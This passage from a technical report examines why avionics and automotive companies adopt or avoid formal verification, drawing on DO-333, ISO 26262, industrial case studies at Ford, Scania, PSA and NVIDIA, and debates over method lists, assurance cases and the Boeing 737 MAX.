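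There appears to be no published count of the projects that have claimed credit under DO-333, but studies of why companies avoid formal methods are easier to find. The most relevant is *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013), which the US Air Force paid for. Davis, who worked at Rockwell Collins, interviewed 31 people from nine American organisations, including Boeing, Honeywell, NASA and the FAA, and asked an open question about what was holding formal methods back. A poster on the study, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, gives the number of answers in each category.

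| Category | Answers | Most common complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 | Too little general knowledge of formal methods, too few experts, too little training |
| Tools | 20 | Hard to use, poorly connected to one another |
| Industrial environment | 16 | Analysis takes too long for the project's schedule |
| Engineering | 11 | Uncertain requirements |
| Certification | 11 | No credit for formal methods, authorities reluctant to change |
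| Misconceptions | 11 | Scepticism, too much theory |
| Scalability | 10 | Methods do not scale to large systems |
| Evidence of benefits | 8 | Decision makers see no advantage over testing |
| Cost | 6 | Too expensive or too risky |

Some interviewees had concerns specific to aviation, such as whether certification based on formal analysis would stand up in court and whether authorities in different countries would agree on certification credit. Four complained that formal methods earned no credit, although DO-333 was already available.

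The sample was small and not representative. Davis chose people with a known interest in formal methods, 11 of the 31 worked for Rockwell Collins, and only one worked for the FAA. The counts show what interested engineers noticed, which may differ from why managers refused. Of the 31, 58 per cent said their organisation's use of formal methods had grown in the previous five years.

Later studies also cover other industries. Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 practitioners for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) and analysed 29 of the interviews. Ten named the balance of costs and benefits as an obstacle, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Twenty-two said that it was worthwhile mainly for critical software, and 11 that it was feasible only with well-defined requirements. Avionics software meets both conditions better than most, so they do not explain why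 so few aircraft makers use proof. More than half of the practitioners also developed the tools they used, which may have made them more favourable to the method.

Brugger and colleagues found that keeping proofs up to date as software changes was a major barrier with no mature solution. Airbus and Dassault, by contrast, reported their largest savings in maintenance. The difference probably comes from what each group proves. A contract for one small function, or a limit on the range of a value, often still holds after a change elsewhere in the program, whereas a proof about a whole system may depend on many details that the change affects.

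#### Weighing the explanations

Education was the most common complaint in Davis's study, but training itself is not very expensive. Airbus gives each developer 12 days of training before they start, so training 60 developers takes 720 working days, or about three person-years. But Airbus could keep the training short because it had already built the languages, compilers and guidelines, and had specialists to help. It also hires from engineering schools that teach formal methods. A company starting from nothing would have to find specialists and pay for tools before its first project could benefit.

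Firms that mostly update existing products plausibly stay with testing because they already have the tests, and rerunning them costs much less than writing contracts for thousands of old functions. Airbus made its new process compulsory only for new developments, and in 2018 some of its older projects were still considering whether to move. The evidence for this reason is indirect, because Davis's categories did not include it.

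Uncertainty about whether the authorities would accept proof mattered more before DO-333 than after it. Airbus won certification credit for proof without the supplement, and the authority later accepted plans that made proof the normal way to verify functions. A first-time applicant may still face staff who have never judged a proof. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 experts on DO-178C and the Common Criteria for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, which describes certification as resting largely on documents and manual analysis, with more automated techniques "only slowly adopted, if at all".

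Companies also have few complete examples to learn from. Airbus published the memory driver with its contract and code, and NASA commissioned worked examples, but newcomers also need to see the plans and arguments that an authority accepted, which applicants treat as confidential. In Davis's study, seven of the answers were that decision makers did not see the advantage of proof over testing, and they are hard to persuade without published costs.

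The fixed cost of tools and specialists is the explanation that best fits the pattern of adoption. Both French companies began years before DO-333, so the lack of formal permission did not stop them. Both also write flight control software for families of aircraft and release it repeatedly, which spreads the cost. The shortage of published evidence makes the cost harder to justify, because other companies cannot easily estimate how soon the investment would pay off.

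### Formal tools without credit for proof

Some companies that did not adopt unit proof still use formal tools, often to help with testing. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, automated peer reviews and the writing of test cases, according to its paper *Automating Avionics Certification activities using Formal Methods* (2019). Bernardi and colleagues report that it used model checking in this way for crew alerting, flight control and display software. They estimate that this could save hundreds of person-days on systems with thousands of tests.

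Engineers can generate tests by giving a model checker a false claim, for which it finds a counter-example. In the earlier fire example, the program closes the fuel valve if both detectors report a fire or the pilot pulls the handle. An engineer can have the tool try to prove that the first detector never changes the outcome by itself. The tool returns a counter-example in which the second detector reports a fire and the handle is untouched, so the valve closes only if the first detector reports a fire too. Running this case with and without a fire report from the first detector gives two of the four tests needed for MC/DC. The tests must come from a model of the requirements, not from the code.

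Engineers then run the tests and measure coverage in the usual way, so the authority receives familiar evidence and the company does not need DO-333. Rolls-Royce has generated tests for avionics software with CBMC, a model checker for C that explores executions only up to a fixed length. Urban and Miné explain that such a tool can find errors but cannot prove there are none. This limitation matters much less when the tool is used to write tests than when it is used to replace them.

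Uses like these are easy to overlook. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* states that makers of safety-critical systems routinely use their own formal tools but publish little about them, and that successes often go unrecognised because the technology has a new name. Collins Aerospace's *Injecting Formal Methods into the Mainstream* (2019) lists "code words" for formal methods, including "qualified tools" and "automated test case generation". Any count of DO-333 projects would therefore understate how widely the industry uses formal analysis.

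Smaller projects have also used newer tools. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes drone software that the team checked with ESBMC, another model checker for C, to provide evidence that the source code was accurate and verifiable and to look for memory leaks. The team still measured structural coverage to level B, so the formal analysis supplemented the testing without reducing it.

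*ESBMC* (2026), a survey by the tool's developers, argues that DO-333 offers a direct way to cut certification costs. It cites estimates that programmers write 3 to 12 lines of level A code a day, at about 100 dollars a line. It also mentions work with Lockheed Martin on defence specifications but reports no savings.

Most published accounts of formal methods come from specialists, but *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) reports the views of engineers who tried several tools on their own company's military software. They wanted more automated, easier-to-use tools, much as Davis's interviewees had in 2013.

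## ISO 26262 and the tools car makers chose (2011–2026)

ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in November 2011, a month before RTCA released DO-178C. Until then, car makers had borrowed from IEC 61508. Part 6 of the new standard covers software and, like IEC 61508, rates methods in tables. Part 6 never gives formal verification the highest rating, and few car makers use it routinely. Most draw their software in Simulink, generate C code from the diagrams and test the code against them. Ford, Scania and the French car maker PSA tried formal verification, and their engineers published accounts of the results.

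### What changed from IEC 61508

The committee kept the basic scheme of IEC 61508 but adapted much of the rest to an industry that buys many of its parts from suppliers. A car maker and its supplier must agree in writing who does which part of the safety work. The person who assesses that work may be employed by the same company, even at ASIL D, but must be independent of the project's management, budget and authority to release the product.

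The 2011 edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The 2018 edition added trucks, buses and motorcycles, and its Part 6 applies to series production road vehicles other than mopeds (ISO, 2018).

The difference that mattered most for formal methods was that ISO 26262 has no equivalent of SIL 4, the only level at which IEC 61508 highly recommends them. ISO 26262 therefore did not keep the older standard's strongest encouragement to use proof.

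### The ratings in Part 6

The table gives the 2018 ratings for the methods closest to formal verification. As in IEC 61508, HR means highly recommended and R means recommended.

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D | Difference in the 2011 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal notation for design | R | R | HR | HR | HR at ASIL B too |
| Formal notation for design | R | R | R | R | None |
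| Semi-formal verification of units | R | R | HR | HR | None |
| Formal verification of units | – | – | R | R | None |
| Static analysis based on abstract interpretation | R | R | R | R | Listed as "semantic code analysis" |

ISO defines "semi-formal verification" broadly, as verification based on a description in a semi-formal notation, and gives the example of testing a system with inputs generated from a model. The 2018 edition lists Simulink as an example of semi-formal notation. A company that designs in Simulink and generates tests from its diagrams can therefore claim two highly recommended methods at ASIL D. Running a model checker on the same diagrams would add a method that is only recommended.

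The methods within each of these tables are alternatives. A company chooses a combination that suits the ASIL, should prefer methods with higher ratings, and has to justify its choice. It can therefore argue that a proof makes another method unnecessary. The 2018 edition made that argument easier by putting the methods for checking a software unit's design and code in the same list as those for testing it, under "software unit verification". Previously, according to AbsInt, they were in two consecutive clauses.

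A company that uses the highly recommended methods does not need to make the argument. *Formal Verification in Automotive Industry* (Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues, 2018) reports on eight years of trials at the Swedish truck and bus maker Scania. It lists the lack of any requirement in the standards as one obstacle to formal verification. Managers needed a reason, such as lower cost, to go beyond what ISO 26262 required.

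Besides the ratings, engineers' backgrounds influenced the choice of tools. Most of Scania's embedded software engineers had studied mechanical engineering, electrical engineering or physics, and few had studied computer science. Block diagrams were familiar to them. Simulink was already widely used in the industry before 2011, so the standard mostly confirmed a choice engineers had already made.

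### Simulink, generated code and back-to-back tests

In the usual process, engineers write requirements in ordinary language, build a Simulink model to meet them, and simulate it. A code generator, such as MathWorks' Embedded Coder or dSPACE's TargetLink, turns the model into C. Testers then feed the same inputs to the model and the compiled code and compare the outputs. ISO 26262 calls this a back-to-back comparison test and highly recommends it at ASIL C and D.

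A parking aid might switch on when the car's speed falls below 10 km/h and off when it rises above 12 km/h. The gap between the thresholds, known as hysteresis, stops the aid from repeatedly switching on and off when the speed hovers around one value. The model calculates with high precision, but the generated code may store the speed in steps of 0.1 km/h to suit a small processor. At 9.97 km/h, the model switches the aid on, but the code rounds the speed to 10.0 and leaves the aid off. A back-to-back test at that speed would expose the difference.

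A test that takes its expected results from the model cannot show that the model is right. The requirement does not specify, for example, whether the aid should be on or off if the software starts while the car is travelling at 11 km/h, and the generator copies whichever choice the designer makes.

Companies that write C by hand usually restrict it with coding rules. The best-known set, MISRA C, came out of the British motor industry and bans constructs that often lead to mistakes. Scania's own rules are largely the same. Commercial tools check such rules automatically and look for likely bugs. Using these tools counts as static code analysis, which ISO 26262 highly recommends at every ASIL. The standard does not require the tools to be sound.

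ISO 26262 gives sound analysis by abstract interpretation the weaker rating. AbsInt, which sells Astrée, argues that a sound tool also performs the control flow and data flow analyses that the standard highly recommends at ASIL C and D. A buyer can therefore count one tool towards several entries in the table.

Car makers became interested in abstract interpretation partly through aviation. ITEA's *meeting the challenge of verifying embedded software* describes a European project from 2007 to 2009 whose partners included Airbus, Daimler, PSA and the car parts supplier Continental, and notes that Airbus was the first to use static analysis to verify flight software. Kästner, Miné and colleagues (2017), one of whom worked at Daimler, extended Astrée to programs in which several tasks run at once and might interfere with one another's data. Of the three families of formal analysis, abstract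 interpretation fits most easily into existing work, because engineers don't have to write contracts or formalise requirements.

### Tool confidence levels

Part 8 of ISO 26262 sets how much evidence a company needs before relying on a software tool. The company determines a tool confidence level (TCL) from two judgements. Tool impact is whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or let one go unnoticed. Tool error detection is how likely the company is to prevent such a fault or catch its effects.

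| Could a tool fault cause or hide an error? | Confidence in preventing or catching it | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not considered | TCL 1 | Not needed |
| Yes | High | TCL 1 | Not needed |
| Yes | Medium | TCL 2 | Needed |
| Yes | Lower | TCL 3 | Needed, with stricter methods at some ASILs |

At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends qualifying a tool by validating it or by showing that its maker developed it to a safety standard. At ASIL A and B, it more strongly recommends using evidence of successful past use or evaluating how the maker developed the tool.

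DO-330 requires a code generator for level A software to reach the strictest qualification level unless something else checks its output, whereas under ISO 26262 the generator may need no qualification if back-to-back tests would very probably catch its mistakes. The company has to run those tests at ASIL C and D anyway, or justify leaving them out, so much of the evidence takes no extra work.

The same rule adds qualification work when proof replaces testing. If a company uses a prover and also runs all the usual tests, the tests may catch most errors that the prover misses, and the prover can be TCL 1. If the company drops the tests, a false report of success could easily go unnoticed, so the prover is likely to be TCL 3 and need full qualification.

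Few car makers want to validate a code generator or a prover themselves, so vendors validate the tool once, often have a body such as TÜV SÜD certify it, and sell the certificate with a safety manual and supporting tests. MathWorks, dSPACE and AdaCore all offer tools on this basis. The buyer still has to confirm that its own use of the tool meets the certificate's conditions, but an assessor will recognise the certificate, and a company that chooses an uncertified tool has to produce equivalent evidence itself. At ASIL D, certificates give commercial tools a clear advantage over open-source ones, though there appear to be no published figures on how often buyers choose a tool because of its certificate.

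### Ford's trials on models and generated code

Ford and RWTH Aachen University in Germany published two studies in 2018 on whether formal verification could fit into Ford's process. One team used Simulink Design Verifier, a model checker built into Simulink, on a controller for low-speed parking. *Formal Verification of Automotive Simulink Controller Models* explains that Ford had already tested the model. The team found that the tool fell short of what industry needed, which hindered its use.

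The other team checked C code that Ford had generated from Simulink models of two features. One decides when to disconnect the engine from the wheels so that the car can roll and save fuel, and the other controls the clutch that does this. The code had about 7,000 lines and 112 written requirements. The team used BTC EmbeddedPlatform, a commercial tool that combines several model checkers. All three features in the two studies were research prototypes, and none was safety-critical.

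The table gives the results for the generated code. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others from 112.

| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| The code did not meet the requirement | 20 |
| No violation within a limited number of steps | 29 |
| Undecided | 24 |
| Proved for runs of any length | About 39 |

The tool therefore fully proved about a third of the requirements. Of the 24 undecided ones, nine used constructs that the tool could not handle, such as some lookup tables, and four combined vague wording with complicated filters, so the team could not formalise them.

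All 20 mismatches came from the Simulink models, and the generator had copied them into the code. Four came from a slip such as using "less than" where the requirement needed "less than or equal to". Back-to-back tests would have missed these errors because the model and the code agreed. But some mismatches were harmless. Four were short delays that the designers had added to break circular dependencies, and in one case the engineers had corrected a mistake in the model without updating the requirement.

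The 29 limited results are much weaker than proofs. The software runs once every 10 milliseconds. In one case, with the calibration parameters fixed, the tool explored 151 steps, or about 1.5 seconds of driving. Engineers adjust these parameters, such as the speed at which a function switches on, to tune the software for a particular car. When the team allowed them to vary, the tool reached only eight steps, or 0.08 seconds of driving, in the same analysis time. The team had also shortened the time limits in the requirements, some as long as five seconds, to 50 milliseconds.

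The tool gave only limited results on the full program for ten requirements about one state diagram. The team then generated code for that part alone, about 350 lines, and the tool proved all ten. Small changes in wording also affected how long proofs took. For some properties, the tool finished in seconds with one wording and took hours with an equivalent one.

The team also found a fault in the verification tool. An incorrect simplification could give wrong results when a calculation produced "not a number", the value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. BTC corrected the fault in a later version. Tool qualification is supposed to address this kind of fault, which would have been dangerous in a project that had dropped its tests.

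#### Requirements as the main obstacle

The requirements caused more trouble than the tools. The team found 35 of the 112 ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. The hysteresis rules, for instance, left out the starting value and whether a value equal to a threshold counted as above or below it. The researchers had experience of model checking, but still spent more than 70 per cent of the project's time analysing and formalising requirements, and expected Ford's own engineers to need longer.

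Berger, Nellen and colleagues (2019) proposed a remedy in *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once*, after noticing that most of Ford's requirements had a very simple form. Of 177 properties from the three features, 165 were invariants, statements that must hold at every step. Most of the others stated that if one condition lasts for a given time, another must follow after a given delay. They built a prototype tool in which an engineer fills in a sentence template for one of these patterns, choosing the signals and times from lists. The tool translates the completed template for Simulink Design Verifier and BTC's tool, and generates test objectives from it.

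The templates covered more than 90 per cent of the requirements in each study. They remove ambiguity and avoid the duplicated work of the earlier teams, which had formalised requirements separately for each tool. Engineers still have to decide anything the requirements leave out, such as what should happen at 11 km/h when the software starts.

In *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code*, Westhofen, Berger and Katoen (2020) ran several open-source tools on the two features from the generated code study. None covered more than 20 per cent of the requirements, compared with 80 per cent for BTC's commercial tool. They blamed this partly on car makers' secrecy about their code, which leaves researchers little realistic code for improving their tools. The code also relies heavily on floating-point numbers, which are difficult for most model checkers.

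### Scania's contract proofs

Scania writes much of its own software in C. Its engineers tried deductive proof on a safety-critical module that controls a truck's backup power steering. The module has about 1,400 lines in ten functions, with no loops and mostly simple control flow, which makes it a favourable case for proof.

*Deductive Functional Verification of Safety-Critical Embedded C-Code* (Gurov, Lidström and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to verify a software module with VCC, a proof tool from Microsoft Research. *Post-Hoc Formal Verification of Automotive Software with Informal Requirements* (Ung, Lidström and colleagues, 2024) describes a second attempt on the same module with Frama-C, the tool Airbus uses.

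| | 2017 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements in the document | 27 | 32 |
| Requirements the team tried to prove | 13 | 27 |
| Requirements proved | 10 | 21 |
| Share of all requirements proved | 37% | 66% |
| Lines of contracts and other annotations | About 700 | About 1,500 |
| Computer time | 165 seconds | 475 seconds |

The first team left out requirements that depended on other modules or described behaviour over time. It ran out of time for three of the remaining 13 and found no errors in the code.

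The second team formalised every requirement that concerned the module. The difficult ones were those that described behaviour over time, because a contract covers only one run of a function. For example, a warning might have to appear when a sensor has shown low pressure for half a second. The scheduler runs the module every 10 milliseconds, so the engineers can describe this rule with a timer. Each run adds 10 to the timer if the pressure is low and resets it to zero otherwise, and the warning must appear when the timer reaches 500. The proof then relies on assumptions about the rest of the truck, including that the scheduler never misses a run and that the pressure does not briefly recover between two runs.

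Six requirements of this kind remained unproved because the prover ran out of time. The team studied the code and concluded that it did not match these requirements. The proofs succeeded after the team rewrote parts of the code to match. After talking to the engineers and looking at test results, the team judged that the original code did what the engineers intended and that the requirements were wrong.

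Scania had no reports of failed tests for the module, presumably because the testers had written cases that matched the code even where the requirements did not. ISO 26262 relies on tests that trace back to requirements, but nobody had noticed that this module's tests no longer did until the proof attempt.

In both studies, the teams often used the code to interpret ambiguous requirements. This is a weakness because, as Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge, the verification may then show only that the program does what it does. Ung and colleagues conclude that they still could not say the module was correct, because some requirements were unproved and nobody knew whether the set of requirements was complete. They had also assumed, without proof, that functions outside the module worked.

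The second study took about 40 hours of meetings and several hundred person-hours of annotation for a 1,400-line program. Much of that effort came from adding proof to finished software. Ung and colleagues recommend writing the formal requirements before or together with the code, as Airbus does.

#### Other trials at Scania

Scania's engineers tried to prove that the total in a module that calculates torque losses stays within a given range. They never succeeded, partly because VCC cannot reason about floating-point arithmetic and partly because the module lacked a precise specification.

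They also tried Simulink Design Verifier on the software that estimates how much fuel is left. The tool checked seven requirements in between one second and four minutes each. The engineers found it easy to learn because they could draw each requirement as a Simulink diagram, but they worried that some checks took minutes on such a simple system. Uppaal, an academic model checker, was faster on the requirements they tried, but they had to rebuild the design by hand in an unfamiliar notation.

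By 2018, after six case studies, Scania had failed to introduce formal methods on a larger scale. Nyberg and colleagues also cite an obstacle specific to the company, the very large number of configurations its trucks come in. Much of the software is old code that engineers change a little at a time, and rewriting it to suit a prover would be hard to justify.

### PSA's study

PSA, which later merged into Stellantis, considered formal verification with driver assistance in mind. Its engineer Vassil Todorov expected these systems to take over more of the driving and thought authorities might one day require them to be certified. *Formal verification of automotive embedded software* (Todorov, Boulanger and Taha, 2018) reports trials of abstract interpretation, model checking and deductive proof, which seemed mature enough for industry, and draws on them to propose a way of introducing formal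 methods into car software. The study compares techniques, whereas Ford and Scania measured how many requirements one tool could handle.

*Proving properties of Discrete-Valued Functions using Deductive Proof* (Todorov, Taha and colleagues, 2019) applied deductive proof to a square-root function, which raised a problem common in car software. Small processors often approximate such functions by storing a few values in a table and interpolating linearly between them.

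Suppose the table contains the square roots of 16 and 64, which are 4 and 8. An input of 36 lies five-twelfths of the way from 16 to 64, so the function returns 4 plus five-twelfths of 4, or about 5.67, instead of 6. That is the largest error between these two entries, so a contract could require the result to be within 0.34 of the true root. Proving this for every input means reasoning about multiplication, division and rounding together, which is hard for automatic provers. Testing a few inputs is easy, but the tests might not include 36.

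### NVIDIA's process for SPARK

The chip maker NVIDIA, which supplies computers for automated driving, made proof part of development, whereas other companies had added it to finished software. With AdaCore, it published a development process for software written in Ada and SPARK, the provable subset of Ada used on SHOLIS. Developers write a software unit's requirements as SPARK contracts wherever possible, and the GNATprove tool proves that the code meets them.

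NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* explains how each step of the process complies with the relevant clauses. Its central claim is that engineers don't need to test a requirement that GNATprove has proved. The table compares the evidence for proved code and for other code at ASIL D.

| Subject in ISO 26262 | Code proved against its contracts | Other code |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | SPARK contracts | Structured English in fixed sentence patterns |
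| Limiting complexity | No limit on the number of paths | A complexity score of at most 10, or a justification |
| Checking control and data flow | GNATprove | Diagrams, inspection and a separate static analyser |
| Testing requirements | Not needed | Tests written from each requirement |
| Structural coverage | Proof can replace it | Statement coverage and MC/DC |

ISO 26262 only recommends formal notation, so NVIDIA concludes that it can decide where to use it. The company also argues that formal notation is better than semi-formal notation because it has an exact meaning and a tool can reason about it, and that it can therefore replace the highly recommended semi-formal notation at any ASIL. This is a sensible reading of a rule that asks for a rationale, but each assessor or customer has to accept it.

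Some code cannot be proved, so NVIDIA's process reduces the testing requirements in proportion to how much has been proved. Each unit gets a second, "cleanliness-adjusted" ASIL, which can be lower than its real one if engineers have proved enough of the unit. The adjusted ASIL determines the test coverage required, which is statement coverage at ASIL A and both statement and decision coverage at B and C. Partial proof of a unit can therefore reduce the testing it needs, which DO-333 does not allow within a component.

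The process looks for unintended functions using steps much like those that replace structural coverage in DO-333. Integration tests run twice, once normally and once with contract checks turned on, an approach Moy had suggested for finding compiler errors in avionics.

Back-to-back tests do not apply because engineers write the code by hand, without a model. Where a tool needs qualification, AdaCore qualifies it for use up to ASIL D. NVIDIA acknowledges that replacing inspection and testing with GNATprove carries risks, and relies on the tool's qualification to address them.

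The process covers only individual software units. Engineers must design the architecture, integrate the units and test the finished software under other clauses of Part 6. The document contains no figures on cost or errors, so it shows how a company can justify proof under ISO 26262 but not whether the benefits of proof outweigh its cost. It may help other companies more than another case study would, because it supplies the clause-by-clause argument that a first user would otherwise have to write.

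### The third edition

ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of Part 6 in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. The comment period on the second working draft of Part 1, the vocabulary, closed on 3 March 2026. A working draft is an early stage, before national standards bodies vote on the text.

*Automotive Standards Update*, by the American training company Omnex, forecasts the next draft of ISO 26262 for the last quarter of 2026, the draft for public voting for the last quarter of 2027 and publication for the second quarter of 2028. Part 6 received the most comments of any part, about 300. Until the new edition appears, the 2018 ratings apply, so a company that chooses formal verification, a recommended method, over the highly recommended ones still has to explain why.

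## The case against lists of methods and the rewriting of IEC 61508 (2003–2026)

Under IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, a company chooses from rated lists of methods, and under DO-178C it satisfies a list of objectives. An assessor can check off either kind of list without learning how often the finished program will fail. Critics have argued since at least 2003 that following such a list does not show software to be safe. Some wanted to replace the lists with an argument about each product. Others wanted IEC 61508 to define formal methods much more exactly, and they have had more effect on the standard.

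### A link that nobody has measured

Ladkin's doubt about any link between a company's methods and the quality of its software applies directly to Part 3 of IEC 61508. The standard sets failure rates for each SIL, but for software, Part 3 only recommends methods. Some companies do keep good records. Praxis, which built SHOLIS, tracked the quality of its delivered code for decades, and Ladkin credits it with up to a hundred times fewer errors than the one to three per thousand lines that experts estimate for industrial safety-critical code. But a company's results also depend on its culture and on keeping its staff, and Part 3 covers neither.

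DO-178C has attracted harsher criticism. Ferreira and colleagues quote an expert who called belief in its effectiveness "superstition, not science or engineering". They also report that critics of certification in general consider it a box-ticking exercise with bad incentives. Under the Common Criteria, for example, vendors choose the laboratory that evaluates their product, and may choose a lenient one.

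### The Hercules analysis

The figures critics cited most came from Andy German's 2003 article in CrossTalk, a US defence software journal. German led a group at the British company QinetiQ that advised the Ministry of Defence on certifying large military aircraft. His article summarises static analysis (examining code without running it) of avionics programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines, including flight control, engine control and fuel management software.

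| Language | Anomalies per 1,000 lines: worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (generated code) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (generated code) |
| PL/M | – | 20 | – |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

About 1 per cent of the anomalies had safety implications. An average Ada program of 100,000 lines would contain 2,500 anomalies, and about 25 of them would matter for safety if that share held for every language.

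German also compared code developed to levels A and B of DO-178B and found no significant difference in anomaly rates. The levels differ mainly in MC/DC, the standard's most demanding test requirement, so the result suggested that MC/DC had not measurably reduced anomalies. German concluded that even extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds.

Daniels (2019), one of the analysts, disagrees in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a post to a system safety mailing list. The post identifies the aircraft as the Lockheed C-130J Hercules and dates the work to about 1996. Suppliers were still developing the software during the analysis, and most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification. Testers had therefore probably not finished the MC/DC tests for much of the code, although the comparison seemed to measure the value of those tests. The anomalies also ranged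 from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

The worst C program came from a supplier that had never developed safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. The engineer reviewing it for certification rejected it, and another vendor supplied a replacement. This counts in favour of the certification process, because the review kept the program off the aircraft.

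Daniels accepts the ranking of SPARK ahead of Ada and Ada ahead of C, and the advantage of generated code. But the data included only one SPARK program. According to another post by an analyst on the project, *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, the suppliers varied so much that the best C program had a lower defect rate than the average Ada program. The study therefore gives some support for choosing a stricter language, but very little for the claim that MC/DC is worthless.

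### Assurance cases as the alternative

Daniels was answering Martyn Thomas, the founder of Praxis, who replied that the article had "certainly misled" him. Thomas had co-edited *Software for Dependable Systems*, published by the US National Research Council in 2007, which became the best-known statement of the case against relying on process. Its committee found too little data on software failures to judge which development methods work. It recommended that developers state explicit claims about what their system will do, support each claim with evidence, and employ people with the expertise to make and judge the argument. A company's record of following a good process could support that argument but not replace it.

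An argument of this kind is called an assurance case, or a safety case when the claims concern safety. For the tank valve in the earlier discussion of IEC 61508, the main claim is that high pressure will not burst the tank. It depends on further claims that the sensor detects high pressure, that the program then closes the valve, that the valve closes in time, and that nobody can reopen it while the pressure is high. The company supports these claims with failure records for the sensor, a proof or tests of the program, and timed trials of the valve. A reviewer can challenge any part of the argument. For example, the faulty reset in the earlier design contradicts the last claim.

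According to German, Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted this approach for aircraft in 1992. German recommends starting from possible accidents and working down to their causes. Engineers who listed hazards from the bottom up on recent aircraft produced between 700 and 1,500, with no indication of which mattered most. Starting from about ten kinds of accident gave about 100 significant hazards.

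The argument also shows where expensive analysis is worthwhile. German estimated that a typical military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical software and that one person can formally verify about five lines a day. Verifying all of it would take 100,000 person-days, or roughly 450 person-years. An outside team could carry out a mixture of static analyses for less than 13 million dollars, under 0.4 per cent of the aircraft's development cost.

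#### The defence of lists

Defenders of DO-178 cite Moy and Ledinot's 2013 report that no deaths had resulted from wrongly implemented requirements. A critic who wants to replace the standard has to explain why a method without such a record would do better. The record is weaker evidence for using DO-178's approach in other industries, because nobody can separate the standard's effect from that of aviation's few, experienced suppliers.

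Lists also make certification predictable, because an applicant knows at the start of a project which objectives it must satisfy and can estimate the cost. Two reviewers will usually agree on whether a company measured its test coverage, but they may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. Ferreira and colleagues note that some companies also expect certification to provide legal protection, and a checked list is easier to show to a court than a reviewer's opinion.

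An assurance case can also fail. If it is written to justify a decision already made, it can be as uninformative as a completed checklist, and it is harder to check. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and left many of its hazards unresolved. Ladkin notes that the accident involved no software issues and cites it as an example of operators failing to repeat the hazard analysis after a hazard came to light in service.

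The two approaches overlap more than one would expect from the debate. DO-178C contains an implicit argument, which the NASA engineer Michael Holloway has reconstructed as an explicit assurance case. A company could satisfy the list and also show a reviewer how each item supports a claim about the aircraft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show a limit that lists of methods and proofs of code share. The aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight control software. When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

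MCAS took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and if the pilots moved it back, MCAS could act again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control. A false reading from one sensor also triggered MCAS on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

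Investigators traced the accidents to the design and the assumptions behind it, and did not find that the code departed from its requirements. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as "major" in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The rule that no single fault may cause the failure applies to catastrophic conditions, so this classification made it easier to accept a design with one sensor.

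If Boeing had written the requirements as a contract and proved the code against it, the proof would have confirmed that the software commands the nose down whenever the input angle exceeds the limit and the other conditions hold, even when the angle reading is false. Full MC/DC would not have revealed this problem either.

Formal methods could still have helped earlier. An engineer could have modelled the sensors, software and stabiliser, and used a model checker to test whether one faulty sensor could move the stabiliser further than the pilots could counter. The tool would easily have found such a sequence of events. But someone first had to think of that property and believe that it mattered, as with a claim in an assurance case. Before the aircraft returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once for each steep-angle event and leave the pilots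 enough control to override it.

### Ladkin's objection to the term "formal methods"

Ladkin, too, wanted developers to argue for the safety of their products, and he also had a narrower complaint about the tables. They list "formal methods" alongside entries such as "reliability block diagrams", a specific way to calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts. Formal methods are a large class of techniques with different purposes, so a developer who claims to have used them has said very little.

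*The Use of Formal Methods* illustrates this with three cases. In the first, an experienced engineer writes the requirements and design in logic and uses a theorem prover to show that the design fulfils the requirements. Most people would call this a formal method. In the second, the company gives the same task to a summer intern who wants to learn the tool. The intern does well and earns university credit, but an assessor would have reason to doubt the result. In the third, the design is drawn in UML, a widely used diagram notation without a single exact meaning. Most experts would not call this formal. But if a commercial tool generates C code directly from the diagrams, the generator gives them an exact meaning, and the developer could perhaps claim the entry in the table, even if nobody on the team fully understands the resulting behaviour.

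None of these cases assures the quality of the product. The intern may have misread the prover's output, or the company may have changed the design after the proof. The engineer's proof does not cover the code, and engineers can read the same UML diagram in different ways.

#### The 26 tasks

Ladkin therefore proposed to replace the single label with a list of tasks for which mature formal techniques exist. He worked on it with the Finsbury Group, an informal circle in London that included Knight, Littlewood, Strigini and Thomas. Rushby joined the discussion by email and suggested the last task on the list, programs that monitor other programs while they run. The 26 tasks fall into these groups:

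| Stage | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 6 | Writing them in a formal notation; proving that they are consistent |
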